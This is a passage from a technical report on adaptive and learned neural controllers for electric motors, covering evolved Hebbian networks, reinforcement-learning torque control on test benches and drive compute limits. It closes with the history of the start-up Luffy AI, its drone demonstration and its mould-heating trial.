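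Steps 2 to 5 form the outer loop, which ends before the product ships. The weight changes inside step 3 are the inner loop. On the real motor, only the inner loop continues, with the coefficients frozen.

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, carried out step 5 with an evolution strategy, which uses every copy's score and not only the best ones:

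h_new = h + α/(nσ) · Σ F(h + σε_i) · ε_i

Here h is the list of coefficients, each ε_i is a list of random numbers, σ sets the size of the random changes, F is the score, n is the number of copies, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose a single coefficient is 1.0, σ = 0.1, α = 0.01 and there are two copies. The copy with 1.1 scores 11 and the copy with 0.9 scores 10. The coefficient moves by 0.01/(2 × 0.1) × (11 − 10) = 0.05, to 1.05.

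Adaptation helps because the simulated motors in step 1 vary. If they were all identical, one good set of fixed weights would score just as well as a rule that changes the weights. When the set includes both light and heavy machines, a network that has fixed weights and receives only the present error has to compromise cautiously between them, like the gains that slowed the light machine's recovery more than ninefold in the earlier example. A rule that adjusts the weights to suit each machine can do better.

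Throwing away the weights in step 5 matters for a similar reason. The textbook chapter *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning* describes simulated robots that had to run forwards in some episodes and backwards in others. They adjusted their weights by trial and error within each episode. When each generation inherited the weights its parents had learned, the search tended to get stuck on robots that could only run backwards well. Robots that inherited only the starting weights handled both directions better. But inheriting learned weights worked better on a second task, in which the target speed rose in small steps from one episode to the next.

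In his interview with IoT Insider, Matthew Carr compared Luffy AI's method to a newborn deer, which can walk within an hour because its brain is primed to adapt to its body. Najarro and Risi introduce their work with almost the same comparison. In both comparisons, the individual adapts quickly using an ability that evolution provided.

### From 12 neurons to 12,288 connections

David Chalmers tried the idea in 1990, before the robots that made it known. He evolved rules for changing the weights of a small network that received training signals. The search produced the delta rule, already a standard method, which corrects each weight in proportion to the error.

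Urzelai and Floreano (2001), at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, did without the training signals in *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses*. Their robot, a small wheeled Khepera, had to drive over a black patch to switch on a lamp and then wait under the lamp. Its score was the share of its 50-second run that it spent there with the light on. The network had 12 neurons and 144 connections, and every weight began at a small random value and changed ten times a second.

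Each neuron used one of four Hebbian rules, selected by evolution. The simplest was Δw = (1 − w)·x·y, multiplied by a learning rate. The factor 1 − w shrinks as the weight approaches 1, which keeps the weight from growing without limit. Two of the others also weakened a connection when only one of its two neurons was active, and the fourth strengthened it when the two had similar activity. A neuron's rule and learning rate applied to all its incoming connections, and all its outgoing signals had the same sign. Encoding these properties took five bits per neuron, or 60 bits for the whole controller.

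Urzelai and Floreano compared these adaptive networks with two alternatives, one with fixed evolved weights and one whose weights changed at random, to check whether any change in the weights would help. The adaptive networks solved the task faster and better than the fixed ones. They also adapted when the researchers changed the layout or the sensors, or moved a controller from simulation to a real robot or from one type of robot to another. The claim that adaptive networks can bridge the gap between simulation and reality is therefore about 25 years old, although the first evidence came from a slow robot with only two wheels to control.

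Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi (2017) reviewed this research in *Born to Learn*. They named the field "evolved plastic artificial neural networks" and included networks whose structure evolves along with their learning rules. *Born to Learn* lists recovering performance in unseen conditions among the field's aims, along with more theoretical ones such as forming hypotheses about how learning arose in animals.

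A year later, Thomas Miconi, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley showed that such a network could also be trained by gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, which calculates how a small change in each number would alter the final error. In their method, differentiable plasticity, the effective weight of a connection is w + α·H, where H is a running average of x·y and training sets w and α. As Najarro and Risi point out, training can change how plastic each connection is but not the form of the rule, which is the same throughout the network. Evolution can give every connection its own rule. It also needs only a score for each run, not gradients, which are awkward to calculate for simulated machines with sticking friction and current limits.

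Najarro and Risi gave each connection its own four coefficients and learning rate. The network for their simulated four-legged robot had 28 sensor inputs, 8 motor outputs and 12,288 connections, so they had to evolve 61,440 numbers.

Storing a separate rule for each connection is awkward on a small processor, because each connection needs six numbers, its weight and the rule's five constants. Luffy AI gives one kilobyte as the upper limit for its smallest networks, which would hold about 170 connections at one byte per number. But connections can share rules, as they did in the Khepera. In *Bio-Inspired Approaches to Adaptive Artificial Agents*, Pedersen (2023) started with many rules and merged similar ones during evolution, which cut the number of rules by orders of magnitude without loss of performance.

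### The robot with an unfamiliar injury

Najarro and Risi trained their networks on two bodies, an intact one and one with a damaged right front leg. They then tested them on a third, with a damaged left front leg. For comparison they used the same evolution strategy to train networks of the same shape with fixed weights. Neither kind of network received a score or any other sign of success during a test. The distances are averages over 100 runs, in the simulator's units:

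| Body | Present in training | Plastic network | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | Yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 | 68 |

Najarro and Risi counted 100 units as success, so the fixed network failed on the unfamiliar injury and the plastic one passed. The plastic network started every run with random weights and needed only 30 to 80 updates to reach good weights. When Najarro and Risi set a third of its weights to zero mid-run, it recovered within a few steps.

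On the two bodies from training, though, the fixed network walked 40 to 53% further than the plastic network. A motor that stays within the conditions of its training would lose performance to the ability to adapt and get no benefit from it. With the new injury, the plastic network also walked less than half as far as it did on the intact body.

These are the best performers from a single evolutionary run. Some sets of evolved rules coped with the unfamiliar injury and others did not, for reasons Najarro and Risi could not explain. They suspected that reliable adaptation would require training on many bodies with random damage. The comparison also favours plasticity because the fixed network had no memory and so could not detect which body it was controlling.

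The same method outscored fixed weights, 872 to 711, in a racing game with a new track each time. The network took a camera image of the track as input, and only its later layers were plastic.

### Weights that settle and weights that never do

Under a Hebbian rule, a stronger connection can make the receiving unit more active, which strengthens the connection further. If a unit's input stays at 0.8 and its output is the weight times the input, a weight of 0.625 gives an output of 0.5. With the coefficients from the first example, the first update then adds 0.03 to the weight. The second adds 0.032, and after 50 updates the weight has reached 10.6. A curve that limits the output to 1 keeps each update to at most 0.07, but the weight still grows.

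Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem when they transferred plastic networks from simulation to real walking robots modelled on animals. After each update, they normalised the weights in each layer by dividing them by the largest absolute value among them, so that 0.5, −2 and 1 become 0.25, −1 and 0.5. This keeps every weight between −1 and 1. They tested plastic, fixed and recurrent networks on rough ground and with damaged legs. They found that a plastic network could walk on the real robot without retraining and keep walking in conditions its training had not included.

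Keeping the weights within bounds does not make them settle. In *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026) examined how normalised weights behave while a simulated robot runs. Their networks had a single layer of 16 hidden units, much closer to what would fit in a motor drive. When the rules updated the weights at every control step, the weights oscillated in time with the robot's stride. When they paused the updates, the robot could no longer move. The changing weights had become part of what produced the gait, and the network was not learning about the robot's body in any ordinary sense.

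They then updated the weights only at every fourth step, using activities averaged over ten steps. With this change, the weights jumped at the start and then stayed almost constant, and pausing the updates had little effect. A collision with a hanging 50-kilogram mass, which was not part of the training, made the weights change again. Once the robot had recovered, the weights returned to nearly the same values.

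The remedy resembles the rule for nested control loops, in which each outer loop has to be several times slower than the one inside it. If an adaptation is as fast as the control it adjusts, the two become hard to separate. On a motor, keeping the adaptation slower would let an engineer switch it off and still have a working controller.

Slower updates did not always produce steady weights. With 20 updates a second and no averaging, the weights settled in 21% of tests, and averaging over 20 steps raised that to 93%. But the criterion was lenient, since weights counted as settled if they moved at less than nine tenths of their initial rate. Dittrich and colleagues used a stricter threshold of four tenths for a simulation of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. In that simulation, the weights settled in only 9 of the 25 training runs that combined slow updates with stable walking.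 When the researchers trained networks to cope with shortened legs, the weights never settled.

All the tasks in that work involved a repeating gait, which encourages the network's weights to oscillate. A piston pump or a loaded crank also has a repeating rhythm, but a fan at constant speed does not. Dittrich and colleagues did not use real robots, and they say it is essential to test in the real world, with noise, wear and sensor drift.

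*Why Evolve When You Can Adapt* (2025) puts the stages in a different order. A genetic algorithm first trains ordinary weights for a simulated e-puck, another small wheeled robot, in an unchanging environment. Hebbian updates begin only afterwards, guided by a measure of how well the robot is doing. This avoids the random initial movements of Urzelai and Floreano's robots, which started with random weights. Such movements would be unacceptable on a motor coupled to a machine. A drive can also measure its own speed error while running, which gives it a performance score that a walking robot may lack.

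An unofficial copy of Luffy AI's website mentions "user adjusted goals", which suggests that the company's networks also receive some measure of success while they run. That would be an important difference from Najarro and Risi's networks, which received none. Other kinds of machine can also adapt after a single round of training. Mobility Engineering's *New Neural Blueprint Lets Soft Robots Learn Once and Adapt Instantly* (2026) describes soft robotic arms that learn a repertoire of movements once and adjust to new situations without retraining.

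### Memory as the alternative

A network can adapt without changing its weights if it has a memory. In a recurrent network, some units receive their own previous outputs as inputs:

m(t) = tanh(W·m(t−1) + U·s(t))

The sensor readings are s, the memory is m, and tanh is a function that keeps each value between −1 and 1. The weights W and U stay fixed after training. If the motor applies a torque and the speed rises only a little, the memory can hold a value that stands for "heavy load", and the network will react differently from then on. The two most common designs, LSTM and GRU, add gates that control what the memory keeps and discards.

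Plastic and recurrent networks may look identical from the outside because both come out of training with a fixed program and adjust themselves in service without a cloud connection. A plastic network's weights can count as a very large memory, but the two kinds of network differ in how much they can store and how they use it. For the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, Dittrich and colleagues gave both kinds about the same number of trained constants. The plastic network then had 368 weights that could change, while a GRU with that number of constants has only 17 memory values. A changed weight also multiplies the signal passing through it, which is the kind of correction a motor controller needs when the load's inertia rises.

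Dittrich and colleagues trained all the networks below by evolution, with 16 repetitions each. The figures are average scores, higher being better, and the plastic network in the third column combines normalisation with slow, averaged updates:

| Simulated robot | Plastic, not normalised | Plastic, normalised | Recurrent (GRU) | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 360 | 364 | 364 | 362 |
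| Hopper | 2,466 | 4,100 | 3,677 | 4,186 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,370 | 7,394 | 4,455 | 3,169 |
| Walker2D | 3,033 | 4,047 | 4,066 | 4,311 |

The normalised plastic network outperformed the GRU by 66% on one robot and by 12% on another, and the two performed equally well on the rest. Without normalisation, the plastic network did worse than the GRU on every robot. On Hopper and Walker2D, a network with fixed weights and no memory did as well as any other, probably because nothing about the robot changed during these tests, so there was little to adapt to.

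A different training method mattered more than plasticity on two of the four robots. PPO, a widely used gradient-based reinforcement learning method, scored 9,645 on HalfCheetah and 7,948 on Walker2D with a larger fixed network, but did poorly on Swimmer, scoring 136.

In a separate test with a shortened leg, PPO did clearly better on the injuries it had trained on, and the plastic networks did better on new ones. That matches Najarro and Risi's result against a stronger baseline, but the plastic networks had six times as much simulated practice, and the test did not include a recurrent network. The evidence therefore supports plasticity over fixed weights for unfamiliar faults, but there is much less evidence on whether plasticity beats a recurrent network's memory. A buyer of Luffy AI's product would want to know whether a recurrent network of the same size, trained on the same simulated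 motors, works equally well.

### From simulated machines to real ones

Every simulation leaves something out. A simulated motor may have a perfectly stiff shaft, a sensor without delay and friction that is the same in both directions. If depending on these simplifications raises a network's score, evolution will favour that network, which may then fail on a real motor. Urzelai and Floreano note that evolved controllers often exploit regularities in their surroundings that the experimenter did not expect, which makes them efficient but brittle.

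The usual remedy is to train the network on varied simulations. If friction, delay and inertia differ from one simulated motor to the next, the network can't depend on any particular value, and the real motor should look like one more variation. Luffy AI appears to do something like this. It trains on physics models and digital twins (simulations of particular machines) and says it works with customers to include physical tolerances and uncertainties in the training, though it does not give the ranges.

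Urzelai and Floreano objected that this remedy requires the designer to know beforehand what will differ. Suppose, for example, that training for the torque rule from the start of this section covered inertias from 0.01 to 0.05 kg m², and a customer attaches a load that brings the total to 0.1. The speed then changes by 0.02 radians per second at each step, so the weight falls by 0.008 per update instead of 0.006. The rule still changes the weight in the right direction, but the weight never fell that fast during training.

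A slipping belt is worse because, while it slips, the motor accelerates as if the load were light, so the weight rises and the network reduces its reaction. The belt then grips again, and the full load returns to the motor. Training on wider ranges of inertia would not prevent this, because the simulation does not include the part of the machine that is at fault.

Adaptation on the real machine is meant to close whatever gap remains. *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning* describes a four-legged robot that trained only in simulation and then adjusted to weaker motors, a 500-gram load on one side and a slippery floor. The robot tried small random changes to its network, measured how well each one worked, and kept those that helped. This non-Hebbian method tests every change directly, but some of the changes it tries will be bad. Such trials might not be acceptable on a production line. A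 Hebbian network avoids them by adapting from ordinary operation, but it usually has no check on whether a change was an improvement.

### What moving weights can do in long service

These networks can have a problem similar to parameter drift, the slow creep of gains that undermined classical adaptive controllers. Under the torque rule, when the light machine reaches a constant speed, the motor still applies 1 newton metre to overcome friction, but the speed no longer changes, so y is 0 and the weight falls by 0.01 at every update. One hundred updates at constant speed, or a fifth of a second, erase everything the weight gained in one hundred updates of acceleration. The weight then keeps falling, and the network controls the light machine as if it were heavy.

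This again happens because steady running provides no information about inertia. A better rule would stop making changes when the speed is constant, and evolution might well produce one if the simulated motors ran steadily for long enough. If every simulated run were a short burst of acceleration, a rule with this fault would score perfectly.

Normalisation would limit the fall but would not make the motor's control loop stable. A network with one input, 16 hidden units, one output and all its weights between −1 and 1 can still have an overall gain anywhere from −16 to 16. In the example that Rohrs and colleagues used against classical adaptive control, stability depended on the gain of the whole loop. That gain can leave its safe range even while a network's weights stay within their limits.

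A network that keeps adapting may also forget earlier adjustments. After adapting to a full conveyor at noon, it may lose its adjustment to an empty one and have to relearn it the next morning. This does little harm if adaptation takes 80 updates and the conveyor starts gently, but it could matter for a rare and sudden condition, such as a pump drawing in air. *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning* describes methods that evolve a good starting point for fast adaptation as weak at learning new tasks without losing old ones. Dittrich and colleagues propose networks with several stable sets of weights and a way of switching among them, which they have yet to build.

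Some classical adaptive controllers have proofs of stability, whereas the experiments with evolved Hebbian networks relied on short test runs. Najarro and Risi's robots ran for 1,000 time steps, and the collision test by Dittrich and colleagues lasted 50 seconds. A motor controller that updates its weights every 2 milliseconds makes 1,000 updates in two seconds and about 43 million in a day.

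## Neural controllers tested on real motors, 2020 to 2026

Researchers who control electric motors with neural networks have mostly frozen the weights after training, unlike those who built the plastic networks. Much of this work comes from a group around Oliver Wallscheid at Paderborn University in Germany, which uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for each result, and learns to choose high-scoring actions more often. Later scores also count, but for less, so the program can accept a small loss now for a larger gain a few steps later.

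### From simulation to the test bench

In early results, the PI controller did better than the learned controller. Traue and Book (2019) compared them over 100 simulated runs in *Reinforcement Learning for Electric Motor Control*. The learned controller's mean error was 0.063, about twice the PI controller's 0.032, and it settled further from its target. An ordinary network has no integral term to remove such an offset. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) describes a learned controller with an added integral part, which was also tested on a simulated motor.

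Schenke and Wallscheid (2021), in *A Deep Q-Learning Direct Torque Controller for Permanent Magnet Synchronous Motors*, turned to torque. A drive's output stage has three pairs of switches, one for each winding, and each pair connects its winding to the positive or the negative side of the direct voltage. That makes eight combinations. In deep Q-learning, a network takes in the measurements and estimates a value for each combination: the total discounted score to expect from applying it now and the best combinations afterwards. The controller applies the combination with the highest value. Training moves each estimate towards

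score just received + γ × highest estimate at the next step

The best setting for the discount factor γ was 0.868, so a score five steps ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one. If a combination scores 0.1 and the highest estimate at the next step is 0.7, the new target is 0.1 + 0.868 × 0.7 = 0.71, so an estimate of 0.6 would rise.

*Direct Torque Control of Permanent Magnet Synchronous Motor Drives* (Schenke, 2026), a dissertation that continues this work, lists the 2021 controller as tested only in simulation. Of 500 versions with different settings, 267 kept the simulated motor within its limits. Book, Traue and colleagues tested a controller for the current loop on a physical motor the same year (*Transferring Online Reinforcement Learning for Electric Motor Control*, 2021). Schenke's survey of the field found that most published controllers had still run only in simulation,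 partly because an untrained controller can damage a real machine.

### Ten minutes on a real motor

Schenke built two torque controllers that learned on a real motor without being given a model of it. The permanent-magnet motor had a rated current of 13 amperes and ran from a 50-volt supply at up to 750 revolutions per minute, which kept its output to a few hundred watts. One controller chose among the eight switch combinations. The other set a continuously variable voltage, and during training a second network judged its choices. Training ran as follows:

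1. A laboratory control computer measured the motor's currents, speed and angle, ran the network and applied its output. The network ran on an FPGA, a chip that can carry out many multiplications at once.
2. A workstation received the measurements, adjusted the weights about every 10 milliseconds and sent them back.
3. Meanwhile the target torque jumped at random, and a second motor on the same shaft kept changing the speed.

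Training ended after ten minutes, and the weights then stayed fixed. The score was lowest when the current exceeded 16 amperes. It rose as the torque approached its target and, once the torque was within 0.1 newton metres of it, rose further as the current fell. Scoring required a torque sensor on the shaft, but the finished controller did not need one.

A network with random weights could soon have driven too much current through the motor. Schenke therefore added a safeguard, a separate program that predicted the next current from the present current i and the proposed voltage u:

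i(next) = A · i + B · u + e

The safeguard estimated A, B and e by least squares while the motor ran, much as the 1973 self-tuning regulator estimated its model. It gave old measurements less and less weight, so its effective memory was half a second in the first controller and a tenth of a second in the second. If a predicted current or voltage exceeded a limit, the safeguard replaced the network's output. Schenke never had to make an emergency shutdown.

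| | Switch combinations | Variable voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | 50 µs | 100 µs |
| Computing time per cycle, average | 33 µs | 78 µs |
| Computing time per cycle, longest | 39 µs | 90 µs |
| Response to a jump in target torque | about 5 ms | 2.2 ms |
| Safeguard's average error in predicting current | 0.27 to 0.43 A | 0.04 to 0.05 A |

Schenke trained each version ten times from random weights. Every batch of ten learned to follow the target torque, but the response times in the table come from the best-scoring network in each batch. The torque was slightly off target when the motor was driving the load and more accurate when it was braking.

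Efficiency was the larger weakness. Both controllers kept a substantial flux current flowing, although flux current produces no torque in this kind of motor. If the load needs 8 amperes of torque current and the controller adds 5 amperes of flux current, the heat in the windings rises by 39%. Schenke suggests that ten minutes may have been too short, or that the constant jumps in target torque favoured a quick response over a low current. The shaft also kept oscillating, so the torque may rarely have stayed close enough to its target for a lower current to improve the score.

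Schenke ran no side-by-side test against field-oriented control and concedes that a performance gap with model-based controllers remains. In the dissertation, Schenke also describes industrial adoption as uncertain, mainly because these controllers lack conventional stability guarantees.

Training may be less dependable elsewhere. EnCN's *RLiableDrives*, which describes a Nuremberg research project running from 2026 to 2028, reports that controllers trained with the same setup varied significantly and that some training runs did not produce a stable controller. Preparation may partly explain the difference from Paderborn. Schenke's settings for the variable-voltage controller came from a search through 7,553 simulated candidates, about a quarter of which broke the motor's limits.

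### One controller for many motors

Training a controller for ten minutes on each motor would still be a commissioning step. Jakobeit, Schenke and Wallscheid (2023), in *Meta-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Current Control of Permanent Magnet Synchronous Motor Drives*, aimed to remove that step with one current controller for motors of many power classes. In meta-learning, the controller trains on many different motors and must then adapt to a new one from that motor's behaviour, without retraining.

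This comes closer to Luffy AI's promise than a controller trained for one motor, but Schenke's survey lists the 2023 version as simulation only. In 2026 the same three researchers published its successor, a torque controller that learned in simulation and then ran on a test bench. *Robust Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Based Current Control of PMSM Drives* (Farah, Lei and colleagues, 2024) describes a current controller that was also trained offline, and Schenke lists it among the few that researchers have tried on hardware. Both results support the idea that a controller trained in simulation can work on a physical motor, though neither requires the network to keep changing its weights in service.

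### How much network fits into 100 microseconds

A current loop running at 10 kHz repeats every 100 microseconds. According to *Machine Learning for the Control and Monitoring of Electric Machine Drives* (2021), a review of the field, the combination of such short cycles and cheap processors has held back the use of machine learning in drives.

A processor running at 100 MHz goes through 10,000 clock cycles in 100 microseconds. For each connection in a network, the processor has to fetch two numbers, multiply them and add the result to a running sum. If that takes two to five clock cycles, there is time for 2,000 to 5,000 connections. But the same processor also reads the sensors, converts the currents and checks for faults, so the network might get half of that time.

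A measurement on an industrial drive gives a similar figure. Li, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Industrial Application*, ran a current controller with 78 connections in 3.5 microseconds, or about 22 connections per microsecond. At that rate, half of a 100-microsecond cycle is enough for about 1,100. With five inputs and two outputs, this allows two hidden layers of 30 units each:

5 × 30 + 30 × 30 + 30 × 2 = 1,110 multiplications

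Wider layers quickly use up the available time, because doubling the width of both hidden layers nearly quadruples the computation. The best network in the Paderborn group's search for a Q-learning controller had ten layers of 560 units, about 2.8 million connections. At the rate Li and colleagues measured, running it once would take an eighth of a second, about 2,500 times the 50 microseconds available. Schenke had to use a smaller network on the bench. The variable-voltage controller had six layers of 20 units, roughly 2,000 connections, and still ran on an FPGA.

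A plastic network needs more computing time than a fixed one of the same size. The Hebbian rule described earlier takes five multiplications to update a connection, plus one to use it. If every connection updates at every step, half of the cycle is only long enough for about 185 connections. A network with two hidden layers of 10 units would need 170, about as many as would fit into one of Luffy AI's one-kilobyte networks.

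The outer loops leave more time for computation. Half of a 2-millisecond speed-loop cycle is enough for about 22,000 multiplications. That is enough for the 12,288 connections of Najarro and Risi's robot network if its weights are fixed, but not if they all change at every step. Updating the weights less often would help.

Counting multiplications can underestimate the time a network needs, because the mathematical function in its units also takes time to compute. *Gradient Networks for Magnetic Modeling of Synchronous Machines* (2026) describes a network with only 23 parameters that replaced a table of 1,134 values in a conventional controller, where it represents the magnetic behaviour of a 5.6-kilowatt motor. The whole control cycle took 73 microseconds on average with one function and 105 with another, of the 125 available.

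### Predictive control in 78 multiplications

Li and colleagues work at Aalborg University and at the drive maker Danfoss. They wanted the benefits of model predictive control, which uses a model of the motor to calculate the best voltages for the next few steps, applies the first and then starts again. Repeating this calculation in every cycle places a heavy load on a drive's processor. Their network does the hard part beforehand, in training:

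1. The network receives the two current components, their two targets and the speed, and proposes voltages for the next five steps.
2. A model of the motor calculates the currents that would result.
3. The training program works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it.

The program repeats this from many starting points. On the drive, only the first of the five voltages matters, so the researchers removed the outputs for the other four, leaving a network with two hidden layers of six units. Training the network doesn't require reinforcement learning, because the model directly gives the effect of a change in voltage on the current.

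At standstill, the model for one current component is

i(next) = (1 − R·T/L) · i + (T/L) · v

where R is the winding's resistance, L its inductance, T the cycle time and v the voltage. For the motor on Schenke's bench, with 0.203 ohms, 1.44 millihenries and a 100-microsecond cycle, this gives 0.986 · i + 0.069 · v. Ten volts therefore add about 0.7 amperes in one step. If the real inductance is 20% lower than the model assumes, they add nearly 0.9 amperes, and a controller trained on the model pushes too hard.

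Li and colleagues tested their network with a wrong inductance, with sudden changes in load torque and current, and in steady running. It performed about as well as a predictive controller they had optimised for the same drive, but took 79% less computing time than that controller's nearly 17 microseconds. The drive had no position sensor, so the network also had to work with estimates of angle and speed.

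This is strong evidence that a neural controller can run on an industrial drive's processor, but weaker evidence that it makes commissioning easier. The training model contains the motor's resistance, inductance and magnet strength, so someone still has to find those values, and a very different motor would probably require retraining.

*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) applies a similar method to a hand tool, using a network to imitate a predictive controller that is too slow for the tool's 1-millisecond cycle. In simulation, an ordinary speed controller repeatedly pushed the wrench's spring past its limit, which causes unwanted rebounds. The predictive method avoided this, and in tests on a real wrench the network stayed within the limits. The comparison favours prediction over a controller that does not account for the spring, but it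 does not show that neural networks are better than conventional control in general.

### A small network beside a PI controller

On a cheap microcontroller, it may be easier to keep the PI controller and add a neural network to correct it. Mouk Elele, Zhuang and Pau (2025), in *Enhancing Field-Oriented Control of Electric Drives with Tiny Neural Network*, did this for the speed loop of a small 11-volt motor. Their network had 1,400 parameters and had to run within 33 microseconds. At the rate Li and colleagues measured, it would take about 60 microseconds. The researchers cut it to between 600 and 873 parameters by removing the least useful units, and stored the numbers in 8 bits instead of 32.

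The published control results come from simulations. In the first test, the original network reduced the largest overshoot from 0.24 to 0.03, but the largest deviation from the target speed rose by 9%. In the second, overshoot fell from 0.25 to 0.08, but the PI controller was a weak baseline because it never settled between the speed changes, which came ten times a second. The researchers also tested the network on the same two speed patterns that its training data came from, so the results give little evidence of how it would handle a new pattern.

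The smaller versions behaved in unexpected ways in the second test:

| Controller | Network's error on the data | Largest overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| PI alone | – | 0.25 |
| PI with original network, 1,400 parameters | 0.62% | 0.08 |
| PI with network redesigned by automatic search, 340 parameters | 0.62% | 1.24 |
| PI with cut-down network, 600 parameters | 30.45% | 0.03 |

The 340-parameter network fitted the data as well as the original but made the overshoot five times as large as with no network. The cut-down network controlled the motor best, although it fitted the data badly. In a control loop, each output changes the next input, so small errors can reinforce or cancel each other. A supplier therefore has to run a controller in the loop to show that it is good, because a close fit to recorded data isn't enough.

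### Induction motors and changing loads

Most of these experiments used permanent-magnet motors. The more common induction motors are harder for a learning controller because the drive cannot measure the flux in the rotor and has to estimate it. Felix Book's 2022 Paderborn master's thesis, *Data-Driven Induction Motor Control by Reinforcement Learning*, compared four training methods on a simulated induction motor. PPO controlled the motor better than the other three, which included an evolution strategy, the kind of method Najarro and Risi used for their plastic networks.

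The PPO controller followed the target torque quite well but was less efficient than field-oriented control. One likely difficulty is that flux changes slowly. If scores lose half their weight every five steps of 50 microseconds, as in the best Q-learning setting, a saving that appears a tenth of a second later counts for almost nothing. Pumps and fans would benefit mainly from this kind of saving. Schenke writes that applying the bench method to induction motors would require replacing the usual flux estimate and redesigning the safeguard.

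Changing loads raise a different problem because they require new gains in the speed loop. Schenke's controllers regulated torque, while the load motor set the speed. Li and colleagues replaced only the current controller and left speed to a separate loop. Their tests with sudden load torques show that the current controller can handle a disturbance, but they do not show that the drive would retune its speed loop if a conveyor's inertia rose fivefold. Many drives already tune the current loop automatically, so the best hardware results are for the part of tuning that is easiest today.

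*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test closer to the mechanical problem, on a bench with three moving masses and an adjustable gap between parts, like the slack in worn gears. The bench's damping differs from the simulation's because of ageing and other effects. The learned controller acts every 6 milliseconds. The researchers ran five separately trained networks on the bench and reported the average and spread of their errors, so the result does not depend on one lucky training run. They also compared the combined method with its model-based and learned parts, each used alone. A trial of a self-tuning drive could use the same design but vary the inertia.

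### Energy and commissioning time

Learned controllers have come closest to matching good conventional controllers at following a target. On the Danfoss drive, the network matched an optimised predictive controller and needed much less computing time. The shorter computing time could allow a cheaper processor, but it does not by itself reduce the motor's electricity use.

The results on energy are less favourable. In Felix Book's comparison, the learned controller did worse than field-oriented control, although only in simulation. Schenke measured current and torque on a real motor and found unnecessary current, but left a comparison of efficiency with conventional controllers to later work. EnCN's project description presents energy savings as a possible result of reliable training, not a measured one.

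Schenke's ten minutes is the closest figure to a commissioning time, but it covers only the training run. Before that run, Schenke needed a torque sensor, a second motor to vary the speed, an FPGA, a workstation and settings found by simulating thousands of candidates. Those simulations used a different motor, which suggests that later users might not have to repeat the search. But an ordinary drive can already identify its motor without a torque sensor or a second motor. To show that the learned controller saves time, researchers would have to time the whole job on the same machine, once with that controller and once with an engineer using the drive's built-in self-tuning.

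## Luffy AI from its founding in 2019 to its first paid trials

Luffy AI first worked on drones and heated moulds, and took up electric motors several years later. Its published performance figures come from a mould.

### From fusion research to a company

Matthew Carr and Alex Meakins met in 2013 at the UK Atomic Energy Authority in Culham, where both were senior physicists. Carr, who had a doctorate in plasma physics from the University of Sydney, worked on the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment with tens of thousands of sensors. IoT Insider traces his interest in combining control with data science to that time. According to Luffy AI, Meakins believed that ideas from biology such as neuroplasticity were the key to networks that could keep learning on the machine itself.

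The company dates its founding to 2019 and calls itself a team spinout of the Authority. The legal entity is slightly older. *Company Overview for LUFFY AI LIMITED (11685353)*, from the British company register Companies House, lists both founders as directors from 19 November 2018. Rob Buckingham, who runs the Authority's robotics centre, joined the board in December 2019.

By June 2020 the company had received just over £200,000 from the UK Innovation & Science Seed Fund, a publicly backed investor in young science companies. Harper James, the company's law firm, wrote in *Luffy AI completes pre-seed funding to support its transformational research work* (2020) that Luffy AI planned to spend the money on its core software and on hiring researchers. Creative Destruction Lab, a programme that mentors technology start-ups, lists two early projects in its profile *Luffy AI*: controllers for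 heating equipment and a flight controller for drones.

### The damaged drone

In Luffy AI's best-known demonstration, a drone kept flying after it was damaged. IoT Insider reports that the controller adapted to the changes in weight and balance as they happened. The article does not report how bad the damage was, how many flights there were, or how another controller performed with the same damage.

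Moderate propeller damage would reveal little difference between an adaptive network and an ordinary controller. A drone with four propellers hovers when each one lifts a quarter of the weight. If a chipped blade makes one propeller lift 20% less at the same speed, the drone tips towards that corner. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so the propeller has to turn about 12% faster to make up the loss. The integral term in a conventional flight controller makes that correction automatically. Commands to that corner also have a fifth less effect, but a reasonably tuned control loop tolerates a change of that size.

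Engineers have dealt with severe drone damage without neural networks. Robohub's *Quadrocopter failsafe algorithm recovery after propeller loss* describes an ETH Zurich algorithm that keeps a quadcopter in the air after it loses one, two or even three propellers. In TU Delft's *Demo of fault tolerant control of damaged drone in high speed flight*, researchers simulated a rear rotor failure on a drone flying at 6 metres a second in a wind tunnel. An adaptive controller with no neural network recovered and landed the drone, although a camera system outside the drone supplied its position.

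By 2019, other researchers had also flown a drone using a neural network trained in simulation, as Boston University's *Neuroflight Is the World’s First Neural-Network-Enabled Drone Controller* describes. Luffy AI's demonstration could still be an advance if its network was much smaller or coped with a wider range of faults, but showing this would require testing both networks on the same drone with the same broken parts.

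### Heating a mould zone by zone

In July 2022 Chrysalix Venture Capital (2022), an industrial technology investor, announced that it had put seed money into Luffy AI. Charles Haythornthwaite, one of Chrysalix's senior partners, had joined the board that April. According to FinSMEs' *Luffy AI Receives Investment from Chrysalix Venture Capital* (2022), the company did not disclose the amount and planned to spend the next 18 months building its core technology and running commercial trials.

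The trial with published results took place at Surface Generation, a company in the English Midlands that makes moulds for plastics and composites. Mobility Engineering's *Surface Generation Speeds Composites Throughput with One-Shot Stamp-Forming Process* describes the company's method as adjusting the heating and cooling of each area of the mould separately at every stage of the process. Luffy AI calls these areas "pixels".

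The pixels are hard to control because heat flows between them. Suppose that each zone loses 1 watt to its surroundings for every degree it is above them, and passes 4 watts to a neighbouring zone for every degree of difference between the two. If T1 and T2 are the temperatures of two neighbouring zones, in degrees above the surroundings, the power needed to hold the first one steady is

P1 = 1 · T1 + 4 · (T1 − T2)

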